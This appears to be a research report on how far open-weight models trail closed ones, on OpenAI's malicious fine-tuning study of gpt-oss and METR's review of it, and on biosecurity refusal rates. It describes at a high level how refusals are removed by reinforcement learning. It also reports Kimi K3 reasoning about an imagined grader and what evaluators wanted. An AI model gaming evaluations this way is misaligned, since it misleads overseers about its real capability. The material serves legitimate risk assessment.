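Some of the disagreement is about when to start counting. Kimi K2.6's ECI score is between those of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that November. GPT-5 was the most recent index leader that Kimi K2.6 outscored, and Gemini 3 Pro was the next leader. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was over eight months behind counting from GPT-5's release, but five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro's. CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 counts from the release of GPT-5, the model V4 most resembled, so it is closer to Epoch's figure than it looks.

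The choice of tests makes a larger difference to the estimated gap. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI, which committed to nine benchmarks before seeing any results, found a lag of eight months. On three competition-mathematics tests, V4 scored 96% or 97%, within a few points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On ARC-AGI-2, a partly private set of abstract puzzles, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

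A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. Because the gap is wider on private tests, Epoch's researchers think their own figures may understate it.

One explanation for the difference between public and private test results is contamination, where a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, often because somebody posted them online. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Another is targeted training, which is harder to detect. A developer can build thousands of practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark without copying a single question. This improves the model, but mostly at that kind of task. A private test protects against contamination but only partly against targeted training, since a developer may guess its format.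 Closed developers can do both too, so the difference suggests that open-weight developers do more of this or have less varied training material.

Easy tests also make the gap look smaller. When every strong model scores above 95%, as on most of CAISI's mathematics tests, a much better model can score only a few points higher. Running an open-weight model with the wrong settings, on the other hand, can make it look worse than it is. CAISI guarded against this by hosting DeepSeek V4 itself and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

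The widest gaps are on long tasks. Amazon compared models on DeepSWE, a public software-engineering benchmark, and on an internal set of very long tasks that it keeps out of training data:

| Model | DeepSWE | Amazon's very long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 77.9% | 13.1% |
| Amazon Ergo (open-weight) | 74.2% | 20.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 75.2% | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2% | 44.9% |
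| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 69.2% | 7.3% |

Amazon has an interest in these results because its model ranks as the best open-weight model on the private tasks. But the large gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed leaders has little to do with Ergo. A buyer who looked only at DeepSWE would think Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5.2.

The gap looks much smaller when measured in months. On the very long tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5, which was then six and a half months old, but lost badly to GPT-6 Astra, which was two months old. Closed models improved so quickly at long tasks over the summer that a gap of nearly 60 percentage points corresponds to a lag of between two and six and a half months. For a harmful project that takes days of unsupervised work, the gap in points is the better guide to what an attacker lacks today, but the lag in months better indicates how long that will last.

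Studies also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open-weight developers took to match the closed model that began each one. It found that the time halved with each era. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest when DeepSeek R1 came out and had grown since.

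The estimates conflict partly because they measure R1 differently. On Raschka's index, R1 matched o1-preview 130 days after o1-preview's release. On the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 fell 12 points short, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with its May 2025 update, after eight and a half months. The "halving" is weak evidence because it is based on only three eras, and the lag in one of them could be half as long on different tests. The lag probably did widen after R1 and then narrow again from July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they prefer Fable for their daily work.

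### Closed models that nobody outside can use

Every lag above is counted from a public release, but closed developers have their models before then. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They also calculate that if Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's first Mythos-class model, finished training in mid-February 2026, it was released 114 days later.

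Under those assumptions, the true lag can be far longer than the public lag. Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after Fable's release. Adding the 114 days gives a lag of 289 days, or about nine and a half months. Open-weight developers also hold models back, but in recent cases for less time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within two weeks of offering the model through its own service.

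Epoch's index leaves out models without enough public scores, so it misses capabilities that exist only inside a company. Outsiders can't misuse a service before it opens, so public release is the right starting point for judging how long a service's safeguards are the main barrier to misuse. But time to prepare can start before then. Anthropic let some organisations use its first Mythos-class model before the public could, so they had the capability for longer than the lag from public release suggests.

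### Distillation

Open-weight developers could be catching up by distillation, since training on a closed model's answers is much cheaper than discovering how to produce them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those exchanges would be a tiny amount of text for a model's initial training, which takes trillions of words, but a large amount for the later stage that teaches it to reason, write code and use tools.

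Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The article adds a circumstantial argument. Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but is much weaker at developing software exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced exploit requests, so a data set made from Claude's answers would contain few good examples, and a model trained on it would have the same weakness.

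If this is right, a closed model's safeguards stop its own users from misusing it and also keep some dangerous skills out of the models that others distil from it.

A model could also be weak at hacking because its developer put little effort into those skills, without copying anybody. Moonshot later reduced them on purpose, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon's Ergo has the same profile as Kimi K3.1 Pro, including poor performance on very long tasks, so that profile is weak evidence of imitation unless Amazon also distilled its model.

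The dates limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Five weeks is long enough to collect Fable's answers and use them in a last round of training, but too short for them to account for the whole of a 3-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot could have drawn on older Claude models for longer.

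DeepSeek has denied the charge for R1. Its researchers told the referees of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They accepted that its underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which would have contained text written by AI. Their account is plausible because OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 models from users, which left little of it to copy.

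Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's performance to a large increase in the computing power used after initial training. The company describes using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. It says this training covered hundreds of kinds of work. This is Moonshot's own account, and a developer could combine such training with distillation.

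Cloutier and colleagues describe a more ordinary process in which rivals work out what the leading company did and rebuild it, using distillation to do it faster. This account seems the most likely. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much, which also matters for the dependent baselines discussed earlier.

### Limits on computing power

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. So far the restrictions have not stopped Chinese developers from catching up quickly, partly because followers need less computing power than leaders. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5. Its more speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26, over 80 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out six and a half months after Grok 4 and scored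 slightly higher on the ECI. GPT-5 scored about two points higher than Kimi K2.5, and Epoch estimates that its training used some 11 times as many operations.

A follower saves computing power by using better methods and avoiding experiments that others have already shown to fail. It can also save by distilling, which means training on another model's outputs, so these figures don't distinguish honest efficiency from copying. They also cover only training runs, not the computing power a company needs for research and serving customers.

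Chinese developers may also have had more chips than US export controls were meant to allow. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 processors. In November 2026 the US government extended its controls to remote access, which lets a Chinese company use chips in a foreign data centre without importing them. The rule came too late to affect Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its effect can't yet be seen in any major release.

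It could do more than the earlier restrictions did. If Moonshot's explanation of Kimi K3.1 Pro is correct, the company achieved its latest improvements by using much more computing power, and it can't repeat that without chips. Training on long tasks, where open-weight models are furthest behind, also takes a lot of computing power because each attempt involves many steps.

Even a complete halt in China would at first lengthen the lag by only a limited amount. On December 3, the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. American companies can still buy the chips. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are already public, so a later restriction can slow only its successors.

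## The worst-case fine-tuning study of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous other people could make them through further training. Wallace and colleagues took the larger model, called gpt-oss below, removed its refusals, trained it further in biology and hacking, and tested the result. They named this method malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which the evaluator acts as an attacker and tries to raise the model's dangerous capabilities as far as possible.

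### Why refusal rates say little

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by measuring how often a model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on such prompts close to zero with one additional stage of training, and the model kept its scores on general science questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, without that training, the model responded safely to 98% or 99% of prompts that wrapped a forbidden request in a known jailbreak.

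One of the study's biology tests asks long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%. The 0% score measured only the model's willingness to answer, which an attacker can change.

Refusal scores also barely distinguish one model from another. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares nine open-weight and closed models, all of which scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, a widely used jailbreak test. A high score is some evidence about a closed developer's service because most users can't retrain the model behind it, but an open-weight model's score holds only until somebody modifies the weights.

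Removing a model's refusals doesn't take long. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that people have posted hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed. Refusals may also hide more dangerous capability in larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters with and without their safeguards, and found that the difference in dangerous capability grew with model size.

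### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do a lot of further training on a published one.

The two tasks probably differ more in the know-how they require than in how much they cost. OpenAI needed 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors to train gpt-oss-120b. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which a seven-figure budget could cover. But someone starting from scratch would also need the training data and methods, and would have to pay for failed experiments.

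OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices. An attacker this skilled is still relevant because, as Tse and colleagues point out, novices can download a version of the model that a professional team has already modified.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers implicit or inconsistent. It proposes six attributes that developers should specify before testing, including the attacker's prior knowledge of the field and how long the attacker will keep trying. By that standard, OpenAI was clear about its attacker's technical skill and money, but said little about the attacker's time or knowledge of biology.

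Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to remove refusals, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe prompts. To raise its capabilities, they trained it on biology or cybersecurity tasks, with the tools an attacker would give it. They left out AI self-improvement, the third domain in OpenAI's framework, because gpt-oss was not close to High there and they doubted that a little more training would change that.

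OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss with the same internal system it uses to train its reasoning models. Few attackers have anything as good, which makes the study a fairly demanding test. OpenAI described the procedure only in outline and did not release the fine-tuned weights.

### Biology

For the biology version, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to search the web while reasoning, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improves scores on biological risk tests. They added public and internal collections of biology questions. Early experiments showed that the model was weakest at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so they had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

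They then ran four main internal tests. The expert scores come from the paper and the model card.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on things people usually learn from colleagues or hands-on work | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an 80th-percentile expert | Between the two | One point above |
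| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54%; median 42% | Below both | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols that scientists have used themselves | 36.4% for an 80th-percentile expert | Below | Below |

Fine-tuned gpt-oss was fairly consistently strong on written knowledge and much weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. TroubleshootingBench is probably the most informative of the four tests on that second skill, because its 52 protocols had never been online, so the model could not have memorised them. Twelve scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience set the human baseline.

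The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge shouldn't carry much weight. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. OpenAI tested the release version for the model card and found o3 ahead on that test too, by 1.2 points according to Zhang. A reversal this small between two nearly identical models is about what one would expect from noise.

SecureBio also ran four automated tests with OpenAI, covering dangerous pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare expert knowledge. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In a wider assessment that included manual probing and tasks for AI agents, SecureBio found that the fine-tuned model was less reliable than o3 and lacked its depth.

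Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and within noise of R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking on Gryphon Free Response. TroubleshootingBench was the only benchmark where it had a statistically significant lead over all its open rivals, and the original gpt-oss had one there as well.

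Wallace and colleagues ran several copies of the model on the same multiple-choice question and took the most common answer, but scores stayed flat as they added copies. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Both are easier to obtain than expert training data, which matters for judging how hard the work would be to repeat.

OpenAI had tried to limit what gpt-oss knew about dangerous biology. It filtered harmful material out of the initial training data, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and cut several biology data sets to about half their size. To test whether the cut had made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general scores whose training data had not been cut in the same way, after removing the refusals from both. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini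 on biology, but the two models performed about equally.

The researchers took cautious reassurance from this result, reasoning that if halving the biology data hurt the model's performance so little, an attacker may gain little by putting the missing data back. But they never tested this, and they list extra training on the filtered documents among the methods that might have produced a more dangerous model. The two models compared may also differ in many other ways. The comparison is evidence that halving some biology data has little effect, but it is weak evidence about more thorough filtering, which other researchers have tested with better results.

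### Cybersecurity

For the cyber version, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which a player breaks into a program or system to recover a hidden piece of text. They gave the model a terminal with common security tools and a web browser, but blocked websites that contained solutions. They held back a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

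The training made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In the model card, the fine-tuned version scored 3 percentage points below o3. These scores count a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, which is a lenient standard.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker must chain several steps to reach a goal. Every model scored 0% without hints. Some runs with hints succeeded according to the paper, but according to the model card, no model solved a range even with hints. Wallace and colleagues rated four of the ranges easy and expected that a human professional could solve all five.

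OpenAI had a good explanation for the small gain in cybersecurity. Removing refusals and adding browsing had helped most in biology, but the original model never refused the cyber tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from poor general agent skills. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused tools, or abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in those skills, so a few hundred security exercises were unlikely to improve them much.

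Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 and, separately, had it propose several next steps and choose the best. These methods gained at most four percentage points.

An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how far persistence would go, they fitted a curve to the scores on professional challenges:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

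Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α accounts for similarity between attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts have only the same chance of producing at least one success as 10 independent ones, because the model keeps repeating the same mistakes. The fitted curve reached 75% after 367 attempts.

Wallace and colleagues call this estimate naive. It is probably too favourable to the attacker, since the formula assumes that enough attempts will solve any challenge, and some may be beyond the model. Still, 367 attempts is realistic for somebody searching open-source code on a private computer. Needing that many would be a serious obstacle on a live network, where each failure might alert the defenders.

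### From the scores to "below High"

The study's argument about absolute capability is short:

1. Fine-tuned gpt-oss is at or below the level of o3.
2. OpenAI judged o3 to be below High in biology and cybersecurity.
3. So fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High too.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and reached the same conclusion. It may have relied on more than these three lines of evidence, but outsiders can check only these.

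The argument was strong for cybersecurity in August 2025 because gpt-oss trailed o3, o3 was itself well below the High threshold, and neither model could complete an easy simulated attack unaided. An error of several points would not have changed the conclusion.

The margin in biology was much thinner. According to METR, which reviewed the study's method, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four standard biology tests except ProtocolQA. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology. So o3 was close to the High threshold, and fine-tuned gpt-oss performed near o3's level. The study's conclusion depends heavily on both models being poor at troubleshooting laboratory work.

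Most of the tests were harmless proxies, which measured skills an attacker would need without asking for anything dangerous. The released model refused many questions only on Gryphon Free Response. Proxies make testing safer and are reasonable when they capture the hard steps of a project. But High in biology is defined by how much a model helps novices, and the study included no novices. A model that scores below experts on ProtocolQA might still save a beginner months of work, and a model that passes every written test might not help anyone in the lab. gpt-oss can't interpret images, which would limit its help with lab work that depends on them.

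The first premise also depends on Wallace and colleagues having come near the worst that an attacker could do. They had advantages over a typical attacker, including OpenAI's training system and data sets that a novice could not have assembled, but they may still have fallen short of the worst case. They acknowledge that their training data was small and patchy, with good coverage of cryptography challenges but no examples of real zero-days, and that their agents used only basic tools. Other researchers had got better results by having one agent plan and delegate work to other agents.

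METR also points out that a biology start-up could have legitimate reasons to do major retraining that is beyond the assumed attacker's reach. If it published the improved weights, others could misuse them. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider such a case.

A later model shows how much further training can do with larger resources. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the model, attributes every gain to training after the base-model stage. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on benchmarks for exploiting software flaws. This is a reason not to assume that later models would gain as little from further training as gpt-oss did. It doesn't refute the gpt-oss result, because Z.ai is a major developer and was also improving the model's general skills.

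### The comparison with other open models

Wallace and colleagues also argued that gpt-oss added little to the danger from open models already available. They did not maliciously fine-tune the rival models, and they tested most of them without a browser. To allow for the lack of a browser, they included Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with browsing, as a rough guide to what R1 could do with better tools.

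These differences mostly favoured gpt-oss, so the comparison erred on the side of caution for OpenAI's release decision. But Wallace and colleagues did not measure what Kimi K2 or Qwen3, which were already public, could do after malicious fine-tuning.

A fairer comparison uses the models as released, all without browsing. On most biology tests, at least one other open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

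The result also depended on when the comparison was made. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned version generally better than that model. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI added them and found them competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. According to Transformer, OpenAI had delayed the release in July for more safety testing. The delay therefore reduced the measured marginal risk, partly because two other companies had raised the baseline. The comparison was accurate on the day of release, but the same model would have appeared to add more risk a month earlier.

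Wallace and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability. In the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they called the "net new harm" limited, replacing an earlier sentence about the results contributing to the release decision.

### METR's review

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the testing, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether publishing the weights was wise. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says these conditions did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

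METR first saw an early draft, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss experiments, taking the reviewers' advice into account. This order was useful because the reviewers could still influence the design.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the one standard biology test on which o3 had not outscored the experts. An earlier version of the test had overstated models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added training data with deliberate errors in protocols, spelled out its assumptions about the attacker, separated refusals from genuine failures, and showed how scores changed with more computing power. It created TroubleshootingBench in response to the reviewers' concerns about contaminated questions.

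By METR's count, OpenAI fully carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and eight of the 17 overall; OpenAI counted nine of the 17. Across all reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations. One urgent suggestion was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI rejected it, replying that no other test gave the same information.

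The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. The model card lists a few indicative scores, such as 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, but no rule for combining them. Readers therefore can't tell how far fine-tuned gpt-oss fell short of High, or whether passing ProtocolQA alone would have changed the verdict.

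OpenAI said it makes its decisions holistically, considering test results, threat models and available safeguards, among other things. This complicates the second premise, because if o3's safeguards affected its classification, that classification doesn't automatically apply to an open-weight model, whose users can remove safeguards. If OpenAI published its criteria, readers could check whether safeguards affected o3's classification.

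### Later releases

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In the March 2026 journal version of their paper, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

Thinking Machines came closest to following OpenAI's approach with Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it released in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits OpenAI with the framework and describes how the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on hacking. The modified models gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. FAR.AI, an outside testing organisation, also tested Inkling in these areas.

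This covers the first half of OpenAI's method. Thinking Machines describes no additional training to make the models better at biology or hacking, so its result is closer to a measure of Inkling's existing capabilities than an estimate of how dangerous an expert could make it. In the gpt-oss study, removing refusals accounted for much of the gain in biology, which suggests that the simpler test can reveal much of what the full method would. It would not identify a model that improves sharply with specialised training.

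Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and planned to publish the weights two weeks after launch, following further safety evaluation. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, describe this staged release as a model of good practice without mentioning an adversarial fine-tuning study. Yet in the same framework they say worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning are necessary before any open-weight release. Early access helps defenders, but it doesn't measure what capabilities attackers could add by fine-tuning the weights later.

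OpenAI's findings describe models from 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many disciplines, gpt-oss-120b scored 19.0% with tools and o3 scored 24.9%. By July 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 had reached 54.7% in a comparison published by Thinking Machines. The test conditions differed, but hardly enough to explain a score more than twice o3's. Wallace and colleagues warned in their conclusion that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

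Developers can still test newer models with malicious fine-tuning, but the argument from o3 has become much harder to repeat. It requires a closed model that outperforms the open one and that its own developer has judged to be below High. OpenAI already treats GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology. A developer whose open-weight model matches GPT-5, as DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly does in general capability, therefore can't use that comparison to show its model is below High and has to test the dangerous capability directly.

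## Biological capability in open-weight models since gpt-oss

If an open-weight model has the biological capability that led Anthropic and OpenAI to add safeguards in 2025, anyone can now get that capability without the safeguards. It is hard to tell whether any open-weight model has it, partly because neither company had shown that its own model was dangerous.

### What closed developers decided in 2025

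In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including classifiers for a narrow set of weapons-related requests and tighter security for the weights. The company said it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model gave serious help to people with basic technical training. It had not established that the model did so.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. It treated the agent as High in biology but said it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level, which requires giving novices what Wallace and colleagues call "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help they would not have had otherwise.

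Both decisions were precautionary, so they are hard to use as a standard for judging other models. Whether a developer can rule out a dangerous capability depends on its tests as well as its model. If the tests are too easy, a harmless model can pass them all, and the developer can no longer use them to show that the model is safe, even though it has learned little about whether the model is dangerous. Shanghai AI Lab (2025) had a similar problem that July. For biological and chemical risk, it could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in its "yellow zone", the middle of three risk levels, and it said that stronger claims would need detailed threat modelling.

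Benchmark scores correspond only loosely to these thresholds, as results on the Virology Capabilities Test show. The test has 322 questions on practical virology, focused on troubleshooting failed laboratory experiments. According to the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts on matched questions. OpenAI nonetheless judged o3 to be below High, meaning it did not conclude that the model would enable a novice.

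The same uncertainty has since arisen at higher thresholds. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic warned that a clear answer about its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". In September 2026 it still made an inability claim about novel weapons for a stronger model, so the warning was not a finding that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

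### How the newer open-weight models score

The safety non-profit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on biology and cyber tasks. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so a model a few months behind it would still be ahead of the ones that prompted the 2025 decisions. But the article reports one overall result for both domains and no biology scores, so the gap in biology could be larger or smaller than the gap in cyber.

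CAISI found GLM-5.2 close to the closed models on general science. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had first limited to a handful of organisations, scored 83.0%. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so the difference between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 could be noise. On PortBench, a software benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to have been nearer the frontier in scientific knowledge than in software work, although olympiad scores are weak evidence of whether a model can rescue a failed experiment.

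Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio, tests the model on short tasks from ordinary biological research, in drug development and "-omics" (the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules). Kimi K3 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of them. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 nine months after Opus 4, the model that prompted the company to strengthen its safeguards.

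In the 2,544 runs it collected, LatchBio also noticed that Kimi K3 kept referring to a "grader", even where none existed, and that much of its reasoning consisted of guesses about what the evaluation's writer wanted. Its scores may still be accurate for tasks that have an answer key, but they could overstate how much it would help somebody in a laboratory, where there isn't one.

A lag of a few months may also matter less for practical virology than for coding, because closed models have been improving more slowly in virology. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for that model, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026. If those results are comparable with o3's original score, the frontier score rose by about eight points in the year before GPT-5.5.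 At that rate, a model six months behind would score only about four points lower, still more than twice the average expert's score.

Models are improving faster on rarer knowledge. On World-Class Bio, a SecureBio test of facts that only a few specialists know, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which was two months older. An open-weight model that trails by half a year could be well behind on that test. That gap would matter more for a threshold about replacing scarce experts than for one about helping novices with known pathogens.

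The lag is probably also longer when a model has to work on its own. SecureBio had GPT-5.6 Sol reproduce published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and on average it recovered 82% of the original tools' performance. This work is difficult in many of the same ways as long software tasks, on which open-weight models have been weakest.

The best open-weight models have probably passed the level of biological capability at which Anthropic and OpenAI stopped ruling out that their models could seriously help novices. No single result here establishes this, but most of them support it. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was already near o3 in August 2025, and by the following summer GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were performing like closed models from late 2025 or early 2026. If GLM-5.2 was past that level on release, open-weight developers reached it at most 13 months after Claude Opus 4 and 11 months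 after ChatGPT agent. The real lag could be much shorter, since an earlier model may have reached it without anyone running the right tests.

Better evidence would come from testing the 2025 closed models and the 2026 open ones side by side on laboratory troubleshooting, with refusals removed from both. Recent public testing has concentrated on hacking instead. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

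### How readily they answer

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 used biology to test the model's safeguards rather than its capability. CAISI asked the model a private set of sensitive biological questions, with and without publicly known jailbreaks, and measured how often it complied and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison but much more often than the American ones, and its answers contained more detail than theirs.

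CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so its results don't measure how much biological help GLM-5.2 provides. A confident, detailed but wrong protocol would count as a failure of the safeguards, even though it might set an attacker back by weeks. CAISI also left the model's trained refusals in place, so the results don't show the most an attacker could get from it, and CAISI calls them a lower bound for that reason. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. That is somewhat reassuring about people who only know how to paste in a prompt, but not about people who can download a modified copy.

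SecureBio made a wider comparison of 52 open-weight and closed models, using a benchmark of 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes three groups of prompts:

| Prompts | Number | What SecureBio thinks a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Information with the highest potential for catastrophe | 249 | Refuse everyone |
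| Research knowledge that people could misuse | 149 | Refuse the public, but answer verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including topics close to the boundary | 144 | Answer everyone |

The most cautious closed model refused nearly all the questions in the first two groups, while the best open-weight model refused less than half. Nearly every model answered almost all the harmless questions, so the permissive models' low refusal rates can't be justified as necessary for being useful to biologists.

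Closed services' refusal rates also vary a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts after its limited release. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose by almost 30% within three months because Google added an API-level block, while refusals by GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell.

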